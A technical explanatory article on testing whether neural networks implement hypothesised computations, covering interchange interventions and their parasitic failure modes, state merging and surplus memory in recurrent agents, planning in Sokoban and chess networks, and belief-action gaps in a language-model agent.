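To see what they have found with a map, the researchers plot the model's output across the two-dimensional subspace. For each point on a grid, they take a random test prompt, move its activations to that point and record how the output changes. They then mark where the prompts' unaltered activations lie.

In ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects lie in the region where the model assigns singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones, and prompts with plural subjects lie in the region where plural verbs are more likely. Moving a prompt from one group to the other therefore changes which verb form is more likely.

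In the plots for the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of prompts are clearly separated along one diagonal, but both lie in a region where the output doesn't change. The output changes only along the other diagonal, to a plural verb for the gender rule and by plus or minus ten for the carry. To change the answer, the swap has to push a prompt away from both groups.

The right angle between the diagonals is less informative than it looks, because the linear part of the map can change angles within the plane. A better sign is whether the line between the two groups crosses an output boundary, because that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the parasitic cases, this line runs parallel to the boundaries, so the difference between the groups doesn't affect the output by itself.

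### How well the remedies work

Simpler maps prevent the worst cases. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler, and the score with a rotation followed the model's own skill more closely than the nonlinear scores did. This suggests that rotations measure something real. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and its authors admit they can't justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Rotations also revived Network C's counter and missed the packed counts.

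A tester can instead report the score at several levels of complexity and compare it with the scores of deliberately wrong hypotheses, such as the carries worth one to nine. These controls resemble the random labels used to judge probes, but have the advantage that each differs from the hypothesis being tested in only one respect.

Testing on unseen inputs works well against maps that have memorised their training data, as the failure on new names shows. But the new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, because the same map generalised perfectly to new sentences with familiar names. The revived counter also fails on longer runs. After seventeen flips the last four slots are no longer empty, and the swap produces the wrong number of heads whenever those slots contain different numbers of heads in the two runs.

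Parasite features can pass this test because they use directions that really separate the inputs. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model judged the sentence's sentiment positive. They tested the map on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, and the swap still made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

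Removing the subspace exposed the supposed carry in Llama, and would also expose the revived counter on short runs. This test can't be used for the gender rule, because the model can't follow that rule even before the removal. The test can also make a parasitic feature look like one the model uses, because removing the whole subspace causes errors if the steering direction has an ordinary function. In that case it is better to remove only the discriminative direction. If the model still performs the task, the output probably didn't depend on the difference between the groups.

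A fourth remedy is to require that altered activations stay close to those the network reaches on ordinary inputs. This rules out the revived counter, which leaves half a head in each of four slots. But it would also rule out the informative swap in which the tester copied Network B's head units without its tail units, since that created impossible slots too. Parasite features can still meet the requirement, because the swap may put the model in a state it reaches naturally on other inputs. For example, a model made to prefer a plural verb after "the woman" might be in a normal state for "the women".

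*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) suggests a different way to restrict maps. Suppose each variable of the reference model corresponds to its own block of coordinates, and the tester always intervenes on whole blocks. The tester can then apply any invertible recoding within each block, linear or not, and rearrange the resulting coordinates while keeping track of which block each one came from. These changes preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, and any other change breaks at least one.

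Their example of a forbidden change starts with two bits, x₁ and x₂, each its own block, and replaces them with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, so the intervention no longer sets a block to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both blocks.

On this view, whether a map mixes blocks matters more than whether it is nonlinear. If we treat Network C's counter and slots as separate blocks, the direction v mixes them and is forbidden. A map could recode the packed counts as nonlinearly as necessary within their own block, but splitting that block into separate blocks for h and t would require a further argument. The guarantee concerns all abstractions at once, so a forbidden change may still preserve a particular one. The theorem also takes the blocks as given and does not explain how to find them. If a tester treats each unit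 as a block, the theorem also forbids the 20-degree rotation that correctly recovered two bits from two hidden units. The only experiment by Zaghw and colleagues is a small synthetic one, in which interventions transferred approximately between independently trained networks.

### The maps of the simulation test

The simulation test uses neural networks as maps, and these are far more flexible than a rotation. How much this flexibility matters depends on the direction of the test.

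A flexible map from the network to the reference model can produce a match by counting the stored heads and tails itself. Chalmers's system with a record of its inputs would pass a test in this direction for any reference model with the right outputs. The low scores of untrained agents show that this is a practical concern.

Flexibility helps much less when the map goes from the reference model to the network, because no function, however many layers it has, can send one pair of counts to two different network states. This is probably why Kuo and colleagues found high scores in this direction before training.

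The training target also matters. Distributed alignment search trains its map to produce the desired output by any route, including a parasitic one. Mikulik and colleagues instead fitted their map to the states the network reached. If they had trained it on outputs, it could have sent each pair of counts to any state from which the network happens to give the right prediction, and almost any network would have passed the test.

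The control used in the swapping tests can also test a map in the simulation test. For the coin, a tester could fit the map to a second reference model that counts heads on odd-numbered and even-numbered flips separately and adds the two counts before predicting. This model is also always right. No map can recover its states from Network A, which never stored when the heads occurred. A flexible map recovers these states from Network B as easily as it recovers the ordinary counts, so recovering the ordinary counts with that map is no evidence that Network B keeps them.

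## Does extra memory make it a different computation?

Network B fails the exact simulation test in only one direction. It can't simulate the reference model, because one pair of counts would have to map to several stored sequences. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. On the strict view, two machines run the same computation only if each simulates the other, so Network B and the reference model run different ones. On the permissive view, the reference model can be a many-to-one summary of the network, and extra distinctions in memory don't matter if they never affect the output.

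Mikulik and colleagues use both standards. They define computational equivalence strictly, and their trained networks did not fully meet that definition. Yet the title of their paper claims that meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents, and they conclude that their experiments confirm the equivalence.

The permissive view fits ordinary computers well. Two calculators can run the same program even if they differ in temperature or in the contents of unused memory, yet they would fail a strict test that compared their full physical states. But there is a good argument for the strict view. A minimal reference model can simulate any network that gives the right outputs, so showing that it does adds nothing to a comparison of behaviour. If this simulation were enough, a lookup table with 2.1 million entries would run the same computation as a counter.

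### Merging states with the same future

The permissive view relies on a procedure that turns the larger machine into the smaller one. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study it for simulated environments in which developers could test AI agents, and their definitions cover machines with inputs, outputs and memory in general. A reduction is a many-to-one map of states that preserves the outputs and the updates. It amounts to merging bisimilar states, which give the same outputs now and after any further inputs. For the coin, a tester can find these states in three steps:

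1. Put all states that give the same prediction into one group. The empty sequence, heads-tails and tails-heads all predict 1/2, so they start together.
2. Split a group if the same flip takes two of its members to different groups. One more head separates the empty sequence (2/3) from the other two (3/5), so it gets its own group.
3. Repeat until no group splits, then treat each group as one state.

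The sequences heads-tails and tails-heads stay in the same group throughout. Network B's 2,097,151 stored sequences of up to twenty flips end up in 231 groups, one for each pair of heads and tails counts. Merging each group into a single state gives the reference model.

Rosas and colleagues prove that this works in general for predictive models, whose states contain information only about the past. Merging the bisimilar states of any such model gives the same minimal machine, apart from the names of the states. The theorem supports the permissive view, because all correct predictors share this machine. It also shows why strict critics are dissatisfied, since merging depends only on present and future outputs and so erases the difference between counting as you go, counting at the end and looking up the answer.

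Whether a distinction is harmless also depends on the inputs. Suppose Network B drops its oldest flip to make room for the twenty-first. Two stored sequences each have ten heads and ten tails, but one begins with a head and the other with a tail. If the next flip is a head, the first sequence still has ten heads and the network predicts 1/2, while the second now has eleven and the network predicts 6/11. Because the order of the flips now affects the output, a tester who includes sequences of more than twenty flips can't merge the two states.

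If Network A gains an extra unit that stores the first flip and has no outgoing connections, it also fails the strict test, because heads-tails and tails-heads leave it in different states. But the extra unit can never change the counts, so merging those states remains valid however long the run. The strict test treats this network and Network B alike, although only Network B's surplus memory can change its predictions. It is therefore more useful to ask whether surplus memory can affect the output on the inputs that matter to the tester.

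### What merging can hide

Researchers have also merged the states of trained agents. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts an agent's continuous memory into a finite machine by encoding each hidden state with a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. On an artificial task called Tracker, three conversions with different code sizes produced machines of 23, 85 and 91 states. All three acted perfectly, and merging reduced each to 10 states. A fourth machine, which was right 98% of the time, shrank only from 58 states to 50, possibly because even one wrong output can prevent two states from merging.

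In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) object that merging can make an agent harder to understand. They count decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

| Task | States before and after merging | Decision points before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 21 |
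| Boxing | 1,274 → 19 | 0 → 19 | 100 → 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 → 19 | 249 → 19 | 204.9 → 147 |

Before merging, the Pong machine runs through its states in a fixed order whatever the observations, but after merging, the next state depends on the observation in all three states. The two machines suggest opposite accounts of the same agent, yet both earn the top score because the game is deterministic. They might behave differently after an unexpected observation. Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unmerged machine and simplify only its display.

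The lower score in Lunar Lander is surprising, since merging should preserve behaviour. A likely reason is that the recorded runs don't show how every state responds to every observation, so they don't constrain how the merging algorithm fills in the missing responses. The same could happen with the coin. If no recorded run lasts more than twenty flips, the data can't rule out merging "ten heads, ten tails" with the empty sequence, because the correct prediction after either is 1/2. But after another head, the correct predictions are 12/23 and 2/3 respectively.

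A more cautious rule also compares the activations. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses one for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols:

```
merge two states if   the network accepts in both or rejects in both
                and   cos(v₁, v₂) > 1 − κ
```

Here v₁ and v₂ are the network's activations in the two states, and their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. In Network A, the cosine for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads is 1. In the version of Network B with separate head and tail units, it is 1/3, so the two states remain separate unless κ is above 2/3. The tester therefore sets how much surplus memory to tolerate by choosing κ.

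### Whether training removes surplus memory

Mikulik and colleagues attribute the extra states in their networks to the training objective. Networks A and B make the same predictions, so they get the same score, and training on that score gives no explicit incentive to prefer the smaller set of states. Regularisation, which penalises complexity, might supply that incentive, but the researchers warn that too much of it can leave a network unable to represent all the states the optimal solution needs, which rules out equivalence.

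Training can merge states without an explicit incentive. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a 100-unit recurrent network to report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The smallest state machine for this task has two states, "odd" and "even". They trained the network on every string of up to ten symbols and extracted a state machine from it as training progressed. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, like Network B's memory. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once only finitely many remained, the network was correct on much longer strings, including some with 10,000 symbols.

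Their explanation is that merging can be the quickest way to correct an error. Suppose two strings require the same output and the network is right about only one. Moving the other string's internal state towards the correct one also moves its output towards the right answer. For two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe calculate the squared distance D that remains after training:

```
D = ½u + √( ¼u² + w² )
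```

The term w measures how much the correct outputs differ when the same symbols follow both strings. If these outputs ever differ in the training data, w and D are both above zero, so the states stay apart. If they always agree, w is zero, and D equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The term u is the initial squared distance minus a quantity that grows with the number of continuations in the data. Merging therefore needs enough data, and is more likely with small initial weights and longer strings. States for short strings may remain separate, so even a network that generalises perfectly can have more states than it needs.

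All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment agreed on every future output. The calculation includes no noise or regularisation, so gradient descent alone can cause states to merge. However, the parity task has fixed correct answers, while a network in the coin task trains on actual flips, so its targets after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads agree only on average. This might weaken the tendency of those two states to merge.

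The result gives the strict view some practical support. The network began to generalise to all lengths when its surplus states merged, though the training objective stayed the same. But merging isn't necessary for every kind of generalisation. Mikulik and colleagues trained their agents on 20-step episodes, and in the examples they show, the agents still behaved well at step 30.

### Agents trained to predict

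Kuo and colleagues asked whether a different training objective would produce more compact memories. They compared two types of agent. Each had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units and then the part that chooses actions.

The conventional agent learns only from reward. The predictive agent uses reward to train only the part that chooses actions. It trains the recurrent layer and the bottleneck to predict the next observation o and reward r. The bottleneck describes a probability distribution b over a hidden summary m, and training minimises:

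```
loss = − log p(next o | m, action) − log p(next r | m, action)
       + 0.01 · KL( new b ‖ previous b )
```

The last term penalises every change in the distribution. An agent that records the order of past rewards must change b in ways that may not improve its predictions, so the penalty should discourage extra memory.

The six classes of task all have optimal solutions that the researchers could compute:

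- In the ordinary bandit, two levers have fixed but unknown chances of paying out.
- In the dynamic bandit, each lever switches at random between two chances of paying out. There are three versions, which differ in those chances and in how often the levers switch.
- In the stationary Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives a hint about the tiger's position that is right 80% or 70% of the time.
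- In the dynamic Tiger task, the tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.
- In the oracle bandit, described earlier, one lever reveals which other lever pays best.
- In the latent goal cart, the agent steers along a track towards a hidden goal at one end, using noisy information about its distance.

Kuo and colleagues measured state and output dissimilarity in both directions for both layers of each agent. The table gives state dissimilarity at the bottleneck, in hundredths, for one version of each task. In these versions, the Tiger hints are 80% accurate and the dynamic bandit has two levers with matching properties.

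| Task | Network to reference: conventional | Network to reference: predictive | Reference to network: conventional | Reference to network: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Stationary Tiger | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
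| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Both types of agent earned close to the optimal return on all of these tasks except the oracle bandit, where only the predictive agent did. Even where they performed equally well, the predictive agent's bottleneck was easier to predict from the optimal belief. In the Tiger tasks, the belief was, if anything, slightly easier to decode from the conventional agent. A tester who relied on decoding would have missed the predictive agent's advantage, which was that it carried less surplus information. Bottleneck size doesn't explain the difference, since it was the same for both agents. Output dissimilarity separated the two types clearly on the oracle bandit and the cart, but less clearly on the dynamic bandits.

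Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states to equal variance before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues do not describe this step. If they omitted it, a bottleneck with smaller activations would have a smaller squared error in the reverse direction, even with the same proportion of surplus information. Reporting the error as a share of the bottleneck's variance would remove this effect of scale.

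The agent also keeps its memory outside the bottleneck, in a recurrent layer that carries information from step to step. It computes the bottleneck from that layer each time. On the ordinary bandit, the predictive agent's reverse state dissimilarity was 0.81 at the bottleneck but 21.37 in the recurrent layer, where the conventional agent scored 11.43. So the predictive agent seems to store a detailed record in the recurrent layer and a compact summary in the bottleneck. Network B could do the same if its readout wrote the totals h and t into two units before calculating the fraction. Those two units would match the reference model in both directions, even though the network still stored every flip. By the strict standard, the results show that the bottleneck closely matches the optimal beliefs, but not that the whole agent closely matches the optimal one.

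### Removing parts of the training

Kuo and colleagues also changed the predictive agent's training in two ways to find out what produced the match. In one version they removed the KL penalty. On the ordinary bandit, network-to-reference state dissimilarity rose from 1.77 to 4.21. In the reverse direction, it rose only from 0.81 to 1.02, still far below the conventional agent's 5.38, and on the dynamic bandit it fell from 1.09 to 0.45. Learning to predict therefore seems to reduce surplus information at the bottleneck even without the penalty.

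The oracle bandit shows why a tester needs to measure dissimilarity in both directions. Without the penalty, state dissimilarity from network to reference rose from 0.08 to 24.4, while the reverse score rose only from 2.33 to 2.64. The bottleneck had lost much of the belief, although a map could still recover it from the recurrent layer. The reverse score can miss such a loss because a layer that has discarded information can be easy to predict from the reference model, and a layer that never changes has a reverse error of zero.

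In the other version, reward also trained the recurrent layer and bottleneck. The scores improved slightly on the ordinary bandit but not consistently elsewhere, and Kuo and colleagues conclude that predictive learning is largely responsible for the match. Training a conventional agent on reward with the KL penalty would show how much the penalty can achieve without prediction.

### Whether a closer match improves transfer

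Kuo and colleagues then tested whether better representations help agents cope with new conditions. They took agents trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate hints and ran them, without further training, on the version with 80% accurate hints. The predictive agents averaged a return of −15.94, compared with −25.56 for the conventional agents. In another test, agents first learned oracle bandits in which the good lever was always one of the first five, then trained on bandits in which it was one of the other five. The predictive agents learned the new task faster.

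These results show that the predictive agents transferred better, but not that they did so because they matched the optimal beliefs more closely. The two types had different training objectives, and learning to predict may help in other ways. Part of the gap may also come from the conventional agents having a worse policy before the transfer, since the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate hints was the only Tiger setting in which they failed to approach the optimal return.

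Closely matching the original reference model could even hurt an agent's performance on the new task. Suppose two hints in a row point to the same side in the dynamic Tiger task. A reference model built for hints that are 70% accurate then assigns a probability of about 82% to the tiger being there, but the correct probability when hints are 80% accurate is about 92%. Opening the other door loses about 10 on average at 82% and gains about 1 at 92%. An agent that ran exactly the original computation would therefore be too cautious in the new task. Running the original reference model on that task would show how much this caution reduces the return, and whether the predictive agents make the same mistakes.

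Extra memory can also help a network transfer to a new task. If the coin's bias started to drift, the network should give recent flips more weight. Network B could do this by changing only its readout, because its slots still contain the order of the flips. Network A has discarded the order, so it would have to change how it updates its memory.

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the match, researchers could vary them independently. The stationary Tiger task is suitable because the belief depends only on how many more hints have pointed left than right, so many different histories lead to exactly the same belief. The experiment would train four groups of agents:

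| | Bottleneck trained to merge equal beliefs | Bottleneck trained to keep the order of hints |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Reward and prediction | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The training could encourage merging by penalising differences between bottleneck states that follow histories with equal beliefs. It could preserve the order of the hints by requiring a small decoder to recover the last few from the bottleneck. The researchers would compare only agents with equal returns on the original task, then change the accuracy of the hints. If groups 1 and 3 transferred better than groups 2 and 4, the closer match would explain the difference. If groups 3 and 4 transferred better than groups 1 and 2, the explanation would be the predictive objective, whether or not the agents kept surplus memory.

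## Agents without a computable reference

Kuo and colleagues could detect surplus memory because they could calculate the optimal belief after any history. This calculation is feasible only for small tasks. With two levers that each give a reward of 0 or 1, an agent's record of successes and failures over up to twenty pulls can take 10,626 forms, and with ten levers about 138 billion. Gittins indices avoid this growth in an ordinary bandit, but most tasks have no such shortcut. For example, nobody can write out the optimal policy for chess.

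Sokoban is a puzzle game that lies between these extremes. An agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Without walls, the agent and boxes could be arranged in about 38 million ways. A search program can still solve many levels exactly, but its solution gives only the moves, not how a network finds them.

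Researchers therefore test a partial hypothesis, such as "the agent forms a plan and acts on it". This names a variable, the plan, and predicts that changing the plan will change the moves. A tester can try to decode the plan and intervene on it. But the hypothesis has no rule for updating the plan from one moment to the next, so researchers can't run the simulation test, which needs a second state machine to compare with the network.

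### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

The main test case is DRC, a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. It learns only from reward and gets no explicit model of how moves change the board. Even so, DRC agents behave like planners, solving more levels when they get extra time before the first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an agent plans internally. Their definition requires a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

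Their network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each of these passes is a tick. Bush and colleagues looked for two variables at every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't

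The correct values come from the agent's later behavior rather than a reference model, which limits what decoding can show. Sokoban has no randomness, so if the agent always picks its top-scoring move, the board and the agent's internal state determine everything it will do. Some function of the two therefore gives every later move, even if the agent never plans. A successful probe is informative only if it is too simple to compute the future moves itself.

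A linear probe with only 160 parameters, reading the network's 32 activations at one square, far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the raw-board probe but barely improved the probe on the activations. The network therefore seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

Bush and colleagues tested whether plans develop over time by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 episodes, the probes' predictions improved over those ticks. Because the probes predict the agent's own later moves, this shows that the network was settling on what to do, but not that its plan was getting better.

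Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found evidence that it plans better when given more time. Six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the decoded routes became longer and more accurate. The agent also gained time by walking in circles without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. When the researchers had it wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared.

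### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. A linear probe has a vector of weights for each possible value of its variable, and they added the vector for the value they wanted to the activations at a square:

```
new activations at a square = old activations + w(desired value)
```

They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in the other 200 it had to choose one for a box. Each edit marked squares on the short route "never" and set the direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

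| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors (%) | Agent's route: random vectors (%) | Box's route: probe vectors (%) | Box's route: random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers wrote in only part of the long route and the agent had to work out the rest, which suggests that their edits changed a plan and not just a single move. The random vectors are a less reliable baseline than their averages suggest, because their success at changing the agent's route had a standard deviation of 30 to 40 points. The edits to the box's route in the third layer give the clearest contrast.

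Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels and editing only the square where the agent or box currently stood. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.4%. Editing that variable redirected the agent as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if an edit counts as successful whenever any alternative direction works without obviously trapping the box. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

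The agent's direction had a large effect in one study and a small one in the other. The second team later found that this variable matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which probably explains part of the difference. The handmade levels made the agent walk to a distant part of the board, while the standard levels mixed walking with pushing. An edit to one square also leaves the rest of the old plan in place, and the agent may still follow it. Either study alone would have been misleading about whether the network uses the variable.

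### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing update rule in the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the 32 numbers per square, taken across the board, forms a map called a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 that store future moves. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. A tester can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

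Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's move 86.3% of the time, only slightly better than the earlier probe's 82.5%, given a margin of about two points on each figure. Edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the earlier probe. Edits to two other groups succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels hold only the next move, just before the output, so they provide little evidence about planning.

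From the weights and activations, the researchers reconstructed this procedure:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its recurrent weights extend each piece square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until the pieces meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the blocked part.
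4. Where two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues also say that any search algorithm needs a representation of states, a model of what each move leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a way to value the results. The evidence that the network has these parts is stronger for some than for others.

| Part of the planning algorithm | Evidence | Status |
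|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | Erasing and editing channels on standard levels changed behaviour | Tested |
| Model of where moves lead | The weights shift activity one square in the direction of the move; strengthening the recurrent weights by 20% let the network solve longer mazes | Mostly read from the weights |
| Abandoning blocked routes | Making the negative values positive prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones | Tested |
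| Choosing between routes | Cutting the weights between two directions left both routes active | Tested on one constructed level |
| Valuing routes | Strength of activity behaves somewhat like a value | Inferred |
| Switching between boxes | None | Unexplained |

An experiment on route length shows why we need to test separately whether a network assigns values to routes. The network normally takes the shorter of two routes, as a planner that compares lengths would. The researchers started it from an internal state containing two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target. The complete routes would be 13 and 7 squares long, and the network took the 13-square route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network took the shorter one. It usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths. A reference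 model that compares lengths would match the network's ordinary choices but not its choice of the 13-square route.

Two papers with several authors in common disagree about whether the procedure counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had failed to decode a value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore more positions. The 2025 paper describes competing routes and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The competition between routes is fairly well supported, but the mesa-optimizer claim depends on treating strength of activity as a value, which is the least tested part of the account.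 Four more networks had similar channels and weights, but the evidence from them doesn't include the interventions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), applied the same kind of partial hypothesis to chess. It examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without the search program the engine normally uses. Given one position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move. The study tested whether the network represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply.

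The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. They altered each puzzle's position slightly so that Leela's network was less likely to choose the correct move. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

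Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often moves information from that later square to the destination of the first move. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles and usually had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy.

These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not of how often it does so, because the researchers selected puzzles where look-ahead was most likely. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47% in the original set, and the results were weaker in the remaining puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found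 that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

A network can represent the right continuation and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A tester who looked only at the final move might conclude that the network hadn't looked ahead.

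### Extracting a state machine

A researcher can try to derive a reference model from the agent instead of guessing in advance what the agent computes. Koul, Greydanus and Fern did this in 2018 with the method described earlier, which encodes an agent's memory in a few discrete units and merges states that behave alike to produce a complete state machine.

But the states are unlabeled, so a researcher still has to work out what each one means. Merging can also misrepresent the agent, as it did in Pong.

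A more basic problem with planners is that merging states that behave alike would yield the same machine whether a perfect player searches for its moves or looks them up. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the best move depends only on the current board and a perfect player needs no memory. Merging would reduce such a player to a single state, with a huge table that gives a move for every board. Leela's network receives one position and keeps nothing for the next, so its machine would also have a single state.

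The machine for a real Sokoban agent would be larger, because the agent's actions depend on how long it has been computing. But if each transition covers a whole move, the machine omits the three ticks in which the network extends its plan. Recording every tick would include them but require many more states. Extraction therefore works best for agents that mainly need to remember things, such as the coin predictor, and much less well for agents that have to compute what to do from information they can already observe.

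### Belief and action in a language model

Researchers can place a language-model agent in a tiny world with an exact solution and still have no reference for what the agent believes or wants. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model, a text drawing of a 9-by-9 grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The study covers 3,194 moves.

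Probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used activations from the last three tokens (pieces of text) of the prompt and again from the last three tokens of the reasoning. The researchers also estimated how much the agent valued each situation, by fitting values that would explain its moves. They then calculated how much expected value the agent lost by not choosing the best move under its decoded belief:

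```
gap = max over moves a of E[ value after a ]  −  E[ value after the chosen move ]
```

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position decoded (chance is 2.56%) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded position at most one square away | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Possession of the key decoded | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Agent's moves predicted by the fitted values | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Average gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

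After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves consistency without sharpening the agent's beliefs about where it is. However, the model may still have been tracking its position even though the position became harder to decode. The grid is still in the prompt, and a transformer can attend to it when choosing a move without copying the position into the last three tokens.

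The gap is also harder to interpret than the decoding scores. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, so the values fitted before reasoning predict the agent's moves only slightly better than chance. Even an agent that acted perfectly on its beliefs would show a large gap if the fitted values differed from its actual values. The smaller gap after reasoning could therefore be partly due to a better estimate of the values.

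More direct evidence comes from three moves in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, which may have worked out something the original run did not use.

Okcu and colleagues also attached the opening part of the reasoning from one decision to the prompt of another, then forced the model to choose. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made from that prompt. Editing activations near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. Steering towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction.

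Okcu and colleagues contrast this failure with a readout from the same activations, which predicted fairly well how decisive the model was. But being decisive is different from preferring a particular move, so the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the decoded variable, as the researchers also acknowledge. Replacing the activations of all twelve final tokens produced the other decision's move in only 20.8% of pairs, so much of what determines the move seems to lie elsewhere, perhaps in earlier text.

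### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If nobody can write down the reference model, a tester might compare two networks with each other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to judge whether two networks use the same method without stating what that method is. They reason that a network should resemble another network that uses the same method about as closely as it resembles altered versions of itself.

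1. In each network, find the components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The components that do are its circuit.
2. Alter the components outside the circuit to make variants that still use the same method.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activity into another's, and the reverse.
4. Check whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Repeat this n times, and let s be the total number of times the answer is yes for either network.

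```
score = 1 − | s/n − 1 |
```

If the networks share a method, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

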